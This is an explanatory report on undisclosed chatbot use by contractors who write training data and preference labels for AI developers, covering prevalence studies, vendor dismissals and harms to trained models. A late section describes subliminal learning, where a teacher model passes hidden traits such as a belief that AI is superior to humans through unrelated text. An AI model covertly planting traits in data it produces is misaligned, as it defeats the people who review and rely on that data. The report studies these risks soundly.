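# Detecting AI-generated contractor work in human-feedback data

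## What do contractors produce for AI training, and why is it meant to be human?

Human-feedback data are the written answers, comparisons and grades that people produce for training chatbots. Most of these people are contractors, paid by the task or by the hour. They usually work through a vendor, a company that recruits them and sells their work to developers such as OpenAI and Google. The developer is paying for human judgement, but some contractors have a chatbot do the work instead. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, that vendors have dismissed people for this.

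A chatbot is built on a language model, which first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. That skill alone does not make it answer questions. When Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave such a raw model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to produce text about senators, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Developers turn the raw model into an assistant with further training. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model first learns to imitate example answers. A second model then learns which answers people prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

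### A demonstration

A demonstration is an example answer that a person writes for a model to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected demonstrations for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chatbots. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. A contractor given the request "Write a story about a wise frog", for example, would work out what the person asking probably wanted and write the story. The request and story would then join a training set that covered about 13,000 prompts.

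Training goes through the story one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training step raises the probability of the token that comes next in the contractor's story, given the request and the story so far. This applies to every token, so the model learns from the story's style as well as its content. It shifts slightly towards short sentences if the contractor likes them, or towards another chatbot's habits if that chatbot wrote the story.

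### A preference label

A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better, sometimes with a strength rating. This time the developer's own model writes two frog stories, and the contractor picks one. Lambert describes a five-point scale that allows a tie and an eight-point scale that doesn't, though developers often reduce the rating to a plain "A" or "B" before training. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

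The labels train a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for any answer. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

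Suppose the reward model gives story A a reward of 1.5 and story B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. (Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, since only the difference matters.) Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the contractor picked A and about 1.31 if the contractor picked B. Training also pushes on the difference about 2.7 times as strongly if the contractor picked B. A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction therefore changes the model more than one that agrees with it.

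In the last step, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No contractor needs to read these answers, so a few people's choices can have a large effect on the chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some developers now skip the reward model, but they still need the pairs to train the chatbot directly.

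Contractors who label honestly often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answered questions using a web browser, reports 73% for its own contractors. An odd choice is therefore not a sign of misconduct, and a choice alone reveals far less about who made it than a story does.

The five most active of *WebGPT*'s 56 contractors supplied around half of its data. One person's working habits, good or bad, can therefore affect a large share of a dataset.

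### Prompts, rubrics and critiques

Contractors also write the requests themselves. OpenAI asked them to invent tasks for the first InstructGPT models because customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction. Newer projects require more elaborate material. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese retelling of a feature that Josh Dzieza wrote for The Verge and New York Magazine after interviewing more than 30 workers, traces this demand to the lack of automatic tests for some kinds of work. Models could learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether software runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers set out to create one by paying professionals to spell out what makes such work good.

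Contractors produce rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer to a given request must contain. One contractor writes the rubric, another grades it, and a third uses it to grade a chatbot or to write a "golden output", the ideal answer. Some write reasoning traces, which explain each step towards the ideal answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others write "stumpers", requests chosen because the current model fails at them. In mathematics, according to Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a contractor sets a problem with a single final answer, reads the model's attempt at a derivation, marks the first wrong line and corrects it.

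Contractors also write critiques and justifications for many of these judgements, which would otherwise be recorded only as clicks. A critique describes what is wrong with an answer, and a justification gives the reason for preferring one answer to another.

### Developer, vendor, contractor, reviewer

A developer that buys preference labels first agrees with the vendor on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases. The work then arrives in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 and delivered over six weeks, in which the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

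The vendor splits the order into tasks, self-contained units that one person can finish. bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation among these vendors, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. Contractors often do not know whose model they are training, since projects run under code names and the buyer is called only "the client". Other contractors check the finished work, and the developer may never have met either group. The internal documents that Cox obtained include instructions for these reviewers on OpenAI projects, whose job includes catching colleagues who use AI.

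Pay along this chain often rewards speed. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one journalist said her annotation job paid by commission, so she earned more by completing more tasks. A Guardian report, excerpted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater of Google's AI products, employed through the contractor GlobalLogic, who had to complete dozens of tasks a day at 10 minutes each. *WebGPT*, by contrast, paid contractors by the hour, and they took about 15 minutes on average for a demonstration and 10 for a comparison.

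An hourly wage can become a piece rate in practice if pay stops at a time limit. A contractor bianet interviewed said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she saw pay withheld for work that ran over. Under such a rule, a task with a limit of three and a half hours at $45 an hour would pay at most $157.50. A contractor who needs eight hours to do it honestly would make less than $20 an hour, while one who finishes in an hour with a chatbot's help could start the next task.

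Those hours come from a real case, but the wage is only an illustration. 科技迷M describes a retail specialist who wrote stumpers while the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off her computer's monitoring software and turned to chatbots. Her account makes the motive easy to understand, but it can't show how many others did the same.

### Why not ask a model directly?

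Developers use their own models to generate demonstrations, labels and rubrics on a very large scale, at a fraction of the price of human work. Models have largely replaced people for writing ordinary demonstrations. Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers than most people can supply in quantity, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear whether models can replace people for preference labels. Academic studies find that labels from models perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage. Developers also still need people to write the questions and establish the right answers for tests of finished models.

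Contractors are left with the work where a model's answer can't replace a person's. In some of this work, only human opinion can make an answer correct. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts preference labelling in this category, because a model can only predict which reply people like better. In other cases, the person has knowledge that the model lacks. Mercor told Cox that it hires its experts for "their expertise and judgement". This matters for a stumper, whose whole value lies in a correct answer that the developer's model failed to find. A contractor who gets the answer from a similar model may well submit the same mistake.

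A developer that wants a model's opinion has good reason to query the model itself, because it can then choose the model, word the instructions, repeat the query and mark the result as synthetic. When a contractor pastes in the same opinion, the developer pays a professional's rate, which according to Mint can reach $250 an hour for a dermatologist at Mercor, and records the result as human. Zhang and colleagues grant that model-written labels are sometimes more accurate than human ones, but even then the developer doesn't know that the label came from a model.

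### Kinds of AI use

"Using AI" covers several practices that differ in how much of the work the contractor does. In full replacement, the contractor pastes the task into a chatbot and submits the output. In drafting, the chatbot writes a first version and the contractor corrects it, changing anything from a single comma to the whole text. In polishing and translating, the contractor supplies the ideas and the chatbot supplies some or all of the final wording. The instructions that Cox obtained explicitly forbid reviewers from using AI in this last way, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation, though someone writing in a second language might think of it as a spelling aid.

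Contractors can also write everything themselves and ask a chatbot to check it for errors. Every submitted word may then be human, although the chatbot influenced which words stayed. A contractor comparing two answers can ask a chatbot which is better and choose that one, so no text written by the chatbot reaches the developer.

In practice, contractors mix these. The retail specialist asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail at it. She then asked another chatbot whether the request sounded machine-written and, if it did, had it reworded to sound more human. Contractors also vary from one task to the next. Zhang and colleagues model a worker who gives an honest judgement on some questions and guesses or copies an AI model's answer on the rest, so a verdict on one of that worker's answers is a poor guide to the others.

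### Measuring a detector

Anyone who tests a detector must first decide which of these practices count as AI-made. With that settled, three measures recur in the research.

The false-positive rate is the share of honest human work that a detector wrongly flags as AI-made. If a detector flags 45 of 900 honest submissions, its false-positive rate is 5%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of AI-made items caught, here 80%. Together they give an F1 of 0.71. F1 depends heavily on how common AI use is. If only 20 of the 1,000 submissions were AI-made, the same detector would catch 16 and wrongly flag 49. Three in four flags would then be on honest people's work, and F1 would drop to 0.38, even though the false-positive rate would still be 5%.

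For detectors that give each item a suspicion score, AUROC (or AUC) is the probability that a random AI-made item scores higher than a random human-made one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how common AI use is or on the threshold the detector's owner sets for flagging an item, so it doesn't show how many honest contractors would be flagged at a given threshold.

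## How often do contractors use chatbots for this work?

No one appears to have published a rate for chatbot use in commercial preference labelling. Researchers have measured it among crowdworkers, who take short tasks on open platforms, and the estimates range from zero to almost half. For contractors, the evidence consists of internal documents, company statements and anonymous interviews.

### The 2023 Mechanical Turk study

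The high estimate in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) comes from a small experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers asked workers to summarize abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in about 100 words each. The task used 16 abstracts of roughly 2,000 characters each and paid $1 per summary, which the researchers expected to take about four minutes. They received 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates.

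To find out which summaries came from a chatbot, the researchers first tried existing detectors, but GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that they had made with ChatGPT themselves. They then trained a classifier for this task. Its human-written examples were 16 abstracts and the 128 summaries of them that crowdworkers wrote for a 2019 experiment, before ChatGPT existed. For the machine-written examples, the researchers gave ChatGPT the same instructions as the workers and collected 20 summaries of each abstract, 320 in all. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on summaries held back from training. To check whether it had learned only the peculiarities of these 16 abstracts, the researchers also trained it on 12 of them and tested it on the other four, where it was right 97% of the time.

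The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being machine-written. The published estimate of 33–46% comes from using two cutoffs for counting a summary as machine-written. 21 summaries (46%) scored above the 50% cutoff, and 15 (33%) scored above the 98% cutoff. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the lower cutoff and 20% to 45% for the higher one. Almost every worker wrote just one summary, so these figures are also estimates of the share of workers who used a chatbot.

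As a check, the task page recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not receive. Workers typed five of the summaries entirely in the text box, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written at the stricter threshold. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of honest summaries would still clear all five about one time in six.

The other 41 summaries involved some pasting, including all 15 that the classifier flagged. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, since many workers copied pieces of the abstract and rearranged them. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries, this stretch was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier flagged ten of them. A chatbot is a likely source of pasted text that did not come from the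 abstract, although a worker could also have drafted the summary in a word processor and pasted it in.

This is good evidence that many people used ChatGPT for that task in that month, but much weaker evidence about contractors. The researchers chose summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and a worker could paste the instructions straight into ChatGPT. The instructions warned that someone would inspect some of the summaries, but they didn't mention chatbots. A follow-up with 168 workers on the research platform Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), began with the same kind of task, so it has the same limitation.

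A vetted contractor has typically passed a selection process and signed a contract that may forbid chatbots. Reviewers may read the work, and a contractor who breaks the rules risks losing a steady income, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers risked a dollar. These differences should make chatbot use rarer. But a chatbot saves far more time on a task that takes hours, and the chatbots of 2026 can do much more than those of June 2023. The rate among contractors could therefore be higher or lower than among the Mechanical Turk workers.

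The study's findings can't be extended to preference labels. None of the workers had to choose between answers, and if they had, the classifier would have had no text to examine. Veselovsky and colleagues speculated only about other writing tasks whose instructions can also be used as a prompt.

### Three years of chat histories

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report a far lower estimate, 1% of submissions, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they did not have to detect AI use from the submitted work. They matched the times of the chats with the workers' Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Where a chat overlapped with a submission, a language model classified whether ChatGPT's output had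 answered a question or materially contributed to the response. On a sample of 100 submissions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Workers had used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate showed no detectable rise over the three years. Yet 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once, which is compatible with the low rate because the average worker made about 1,750 submissions. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each, while the other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven each.

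Most of a vendor's contractors could therefore have used a chatbot at some point even though very little of its data was affected. Conversely, if one of the five people who supplied around half of *WebGPT*'s data had used a chatbot for everything, a tiny share of contractors would have affected a large share of the data.

The chat histories also contain the best available evidence that people ask chatbots to choose for them. About 53% of the assisted submissions included help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, and 55% included help with something subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. These figures don't measure how often workers use chatbots for tasks that involve choosing, because they exclude the tasks workers completed without help.

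Even for Prolific, the 1% could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues had no histories from other chatbots and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high, because they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use ChatGPT for studies more than the average worker does. They could also see only what ChatGPT wrote, not whether workers submitted it.

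Commercial training work differs from these studies in ways that probably raise the rate of chatbot use. Prolific's studies include many surveys in which people report their own opinions, and a chatbot saves little time on a question that takes five seconds. The analysis also left out submissions that took more than two hours, and some contractor tasks take longer. Workers used ChatGPT more often on submissions that paid more and took longer. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people would be more tempted to use a chatbot on a long, well-paid rubric or stumper than on a typical survey.

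### Asking the workers

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers in July 2026. They directly asked 504 of these workers whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes.

People may not admit this to the platform that pays them, so the rest took part in a list experiment. Each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, without saying which. Only some of the lists included the statement about using AI. If the average count was 1.2 without that statement and 1.34 with it, the statement would be true for about 14% of people. The actual estimate was 14.2%, too close to 11.3% to show that anonymity made people more candid.

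Both figures are hard to reconcile with the chat histories. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the same share as among the observed workers, that would be at least 43% of the whole sample. Perhaps people forget a single question they put to ChatGPT two years ago, or don't think of it as help. The language model that read the histories may also have misclassified some unrelated chats as help, and one mistake across 1,750 submissions is enough to count an honest worker as a user. The people who donated their histories may also differ from those who answered the survey.

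Surveys also disagree with one another. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zhang, Xu and Alvero in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. That is about three times the share that admitted to using AI on any kind of study in July 2026.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 and received 155 usable responses. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot-written ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, who have probably run more studies and so had more chances to notice. A researcher who spotted one suspicious answer in ten projects counts the same as one who discarded half a dataset, so the 44% doesn't measure how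 often workers use chatbots. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had no instructions against doing so.

### Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed account of a vendor losing control of its workforce concerns Scale AI, which also helped OpenAI find contractors for InstructGPT. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme through which Scale AI supplied training work to Google. According to Landymore's summary of the *Inc.* findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, an article for the news site Futurism, the programme was supposed to employ specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded it with what the documents call spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised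 to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT text.

Former workers described how this could happen. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved submissions, told *Inc.* that nobody verified whether contractors held the degrees that clients had asked for. The manager also recalled a day when another team "dumped 800 spammers" into the queue. Former contractors said that many spammers were still paid, and that some whom Scale AI had removed returned by using a VPN, which hides where a computer is connecting from.

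The documents are stronger evidence than the recollections, because Scale AI's staff wrote them to run the programme and had no reason to exaggerate the problem. They show that contractors submitted chatbot-written work to a major developer's project and that supervisors knew. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because "spam" in them covers chatbot text, gibberish and plain errors. The figure of 800 spammers comes from one person's recollection, and nobody knows how many of them used a chatbot.

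Scale AI told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Even if those safeguards kept spam from reaching Google, Scale AI could still have received a lot of it. No outsider has published a check of what the safeguards let through.

Business Insider later found other Scale AI files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, spreadsheets listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "move all cheating taskers". Cheating could mean many things besides using a chatbot. The files also listed contractors whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned", so at least some of its accusations were wrong.

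Vendors also try to prevent chatbot use on preference labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open collection of human preference data, reports that the vendors Scale AI and Translated took several measures to stop their annotators from using language models. This shows that the people who built the dataset took the risk seriously, but not how well the measures worked.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

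Cox's September 2026 report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors working on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to one document. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three described using AI as the surest way to get removed and said that, in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught".

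Reviewers look for repeated words, chatbot-like punctuation such as too many em dashes, and tasks finished suspiciously fast. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since someone who knows the signs can hide them. The instructions also ban GPTZero and similar detectors as unreliable, though Scale AI's supervisors were advised to use such a detector two or three years earlier.

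Contractors on these projects also post examples of work in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But people post examples that already look suspicious, and their colleagues can only give an opinion, so the answers don't show how much of the ordinary work involves AI.

One dismissal is better supported than the rest. A contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI while training OpenAI's models, and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor said. The admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the contractor, but it concerns only one person.

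Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This statement supports the contractors' claim that dismissals happen, but it contains no figures. Mercor also has a commercial interest in assuring customers that it catches offenders. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which retells that report without adding independent evidence.

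A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, sometimes ignored the answers and picked one at random, and sometimes picked the worst on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference with hundreds of other people rating answers, but told Cox that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". These labels were useless as a record of which answer the contractor preferred, and keeping chatbots out of the project would not have prevented them, because the contractor made these choices without one.

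### What contractors told New Scientist

In June 2026, *New Scientist* published interviews with workers who had used chatbots for AI training tasks. The magazine called the workers Alice, Bob and Carol. HuffPost Greece summarised the interviews, and Infrapink, a forum user, posted some passages in English.

Alice said the practice was very widespread. Every company she had worked for had clear rules against it and was visibly trying to catch people, but she didn't think they could stop it. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and thinks "it's only the sloppiest of users that get caught". She felt no guilt, and argued that companies that want good data should offer good contracts instead of very low pay and projects that end without warning.

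Bob worked for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. He used AI for his training tasks, which was against the rules, and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. He said that management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. If that's right, the number of people Outlier removed in any month would have depended partly on how strict its managers were at the time.

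Carol first asked a chatbot to check her work against the project's guidelines because she was terrified of making a mistake and losing her income. After that, it became easier to run everything through one. Many of her recent projects involve inventing scenarios, and she now uses one model to help with the scenario and another to help with the accompanying files. She feels somewhat guilty about it. A contractor can move from checking to drafting in this way without ever deciding to hand over the job, which makes "Have you used AI for this work?" hard to answer with a yes or no.

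These three people know what they did themselves. Alice's view that the practice is widespread deserves less weight, because she can't see how her colleagues work and people who break a rule may like to think that everyone does. *New Scientist* chose its interviewees because they had used chatbots, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many contractors never have.

### Why dismissals don't give a rate

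The number of dismissals depends on how many contractors use chatbots, but just as much on how many of those contractors reviewers catch and how many honest ones they accuse, so it is not a reliable count of chatbot users, even a rough one.

Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors and the vendor dismisses 200 for using AI. If its reviewers catch 80% of the contractors who use AI and never accuse anyone wrongly, there were 250 users, or 2.5% of the workforce. If they catch only 5%, there were 4,000 users, or 40%. If they catch 5% and also wrongly accuse 1% of honest contractors, the 200 dismissed were 125 users and 75 honest contractors, and there were 2,500 users in total. These figures are invented. No vendor appears to have published real ones, so there is no way to tell which case is closest to the truth.

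Comparing dismissals over time has the same weakness. A vendor that doubles its number of reviewers may dismiss twice as many people while chatbot use stays the same or falls. If contractors learn to hide signs of chatbot use, dismissals may drop while use rises. A vendor may also dismiss the same person several times if banned contractors can return through a VPN, as some did at Scale AI.

Counting only rejected submissions can greatly underestimate chatbot use. On Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions with a payment decision in which the worker had used ChatGPT even though the study's instructions, visible in the chat itself, prohibited AI. The researchers running those studies approved and paid for all 60.

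## What harm does undisclosed AI work do to the trained model?

The harm depends on what kind of work the contractor gave to the chatbot. Chatbot-written text probably does little damage to a model that also trains on plenty of human writing. Chatbot-generated preference labels could do more damage, because developers use human labels both to train their models and to check them, and labels from one chatbot are a poor way to check another.

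### Model collapse

The best-known risk of training on machine-written text is model collapse, a progressive loss of quality when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare kinds of content disappear first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has hardly any variety.

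Sampling alone can cause the early stage of model collapse. Suppose one in 1,000 human answers takes an unusual but valid approach, and a model learns that frequency perfectly. If a developer draws 1,000 answers from this model to train the next one, there is a 37% chance that none of them takes the approach (0.999 to the power of 1,000). In that case, the next model never sees the approach, and neither do its successors unless someone adds human data again. An approach that survives one round can still be lost in the next. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this simple setting, the process ends with every answer the same.

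Real models add two more sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may miss the best fit even when one exists. Each generation learns the previous model's mistakes and adds its own, so collapsing models also produce strange text that the first model would never have written.

To test this on language models, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process up to a ninth generation. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34. When the researchers discarded the original data after the first round, later generations did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the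 ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

Contractors who paste in chatbot text don't recreate the harsher version of this experiment, because their text joins a dataset that other people wrote at least partly by hand. It also usually comes from a commercial chatbot rather than the last in a chain of degraded models.

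### Keeping the human data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training set, the models got steadily worse. When each model's output was added to all the earlier data, later models predicted the test stories at least as well as the first. The larger dataset didn't fully explain this difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew to the same size still got worse, though more slowly.

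They also proved a version of this for linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the output of generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it is added, and the error it adds is proportional to 1/i². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65, the total error stays below 1.65 times what the first generation added, however many generations follow.

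The language experiments are limited as evidence about human data because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the "real" data that protected the models was already synthetic. The largest model also had only 125 million parameters. In another experiment, with generated faces, quality declined slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Researchers still disagree about how far accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and other work arguing that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than models trained purely on real data. Part of the dispute is over the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found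 eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because it had levelled off.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions but that the loss of rare content is a real threat. Later theoretical work supports this conclusion. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that models stay stable if the share of real data is high enough.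 A developer can control that share only if it knows which data are real, and a contractor who conceals a chatbot's work makes the share look higher than it is.

### A single round of chatbot text

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested how chatbot-written examples affect a single round of training, which is the more immediate concern for a developer buying demonstrations. Ashok and May used eight datasets covering two tasks, judging whether a text supports a claim and answering questions about a text. They replaced increasing shares of the human examples with examples from GPT-3.5, keeping the total number fixed, and trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on each mixture.

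On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered accuracy only a little, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. Training sets of 5,000 that included just 125 human examples reliably gave better results than sets with none. Matching the benefit of 200 extra human examples took about 17,000 additional synthetic ones on one dataset, but the median estimate on another was only 237.

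If demonstrations behave the same way, a set in which contractors secretly took 10% of the answers from a chatbot would lose very little of its value for training. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) offers some support from programming, where models trained on synthetic solutions performed competitively with models trained on human ones. But both cases are favourable to synthetic data. GPT-3.5 had a source text that tied its examples to real information, and code can be checked by running it. A chatbot's short story or legal advice has no comparable safeguard.

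An average over a dataset can also hide which tasks are most affected. If contractors use chatbots most often on the long, difficult tasks that models can't yet solve, those tasks will have the smallest share of human work, even though human work matters most there.

Ashok and May could measure the decline because people had written the questions and answers in their test. If contractors had taken the test answers from a similar chatbot, a model would have scored well by imitating that chatbot's mistakes.

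### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A new model trained on a chatbot's output picks up its visible habits and errors by imitation. Researchers have also found that traits can pass through unrelated text, an effect they call subliminal learning. In an experiment that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) recounts that the student often names owls when later asked about animals, although it never saw the instruction or the word "owl" in its training.

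A reviewer who read every line of the data wouldn't detect such a trait. That is worrying for anyone buying training text, but the effect has proved fragile. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it is particularly strong when teacher and student start from the same base model, and it grows with the amount of teacher-made data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when researchers gave the teacher its trait through an instruction. A more complex belief, "AI is superior to humans", didn't transfer at all.

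Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the text placed at the start of each conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training and in 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's training service, whose method isn't public, so it isn't clear that LoRA explains those results too.

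Pasting ChatGPT's answers into an OpenAI project comes closest to the conditions in these experiments, because ChatGPT and the model being trained may share a base model. On a Google project, the same text would be less likely to carry hidden traits. In both cases, the pasted text would be only part of the dataset, whereas the student models in these experiments learned only from the teacher's output. For now, mistakes that a reviewer could see are a larger concern than hidden traits.

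### The case that copied labels do little harm

Developers openly train on preference labels from models, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In an early comparison, Lee and colleagues found the results comparable to those from human feedback. If a developer can train a good chatbot on a million labels from a model, a few thousand more undisclosed ones from a contractor seem unlikely to ruin it.

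The human labels that AI labels displace are also far from perfect. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another less than three-quarters of the time. Some contractors are careless, and a chatbot would have produced more useful labels than the one who told Cox about picking answers at random.

Newer methods keep people involved but have models do most of the labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes building a very large preference dataset this way. People label a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those labels then label a much larger "silver" set. The researchers train a reward model on the silver labels and use the gold labels to find its flaws.

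This method works partly because the researchers know which labels came from humans and which came from AI. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also treats the two as separate sources, and defines bias as the difference between human and AI preferences. A developer can estimate that difference only if the labels it records as human really are. When a contractor copies a chatbot's answer, an AI label is recorded as a human one. The success of disclosed AI feedback is therefore good evidence that models can learn from AI labels, but weaker evidence that undisclosed ones are harmless.

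### What LLM judges favour

An LLM judge makes different mistakes from a person. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists biases that earlier research found in such judges, including a preference for answers that are long, fluent, complex or confident in tone, regardless of their quality. A reward model trained on the judge's choices will tend to pass these preferences on to the chatbot. The same biases can also help reveal that a model made the choices.

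*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each AI judge it tested also showed a clear bias towards its own "student" models, meaning models that learned from text by the judge itself or by a related model. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question. It was particularly hard to detect on subjective questions, which have no correct answer to check the ratings against.

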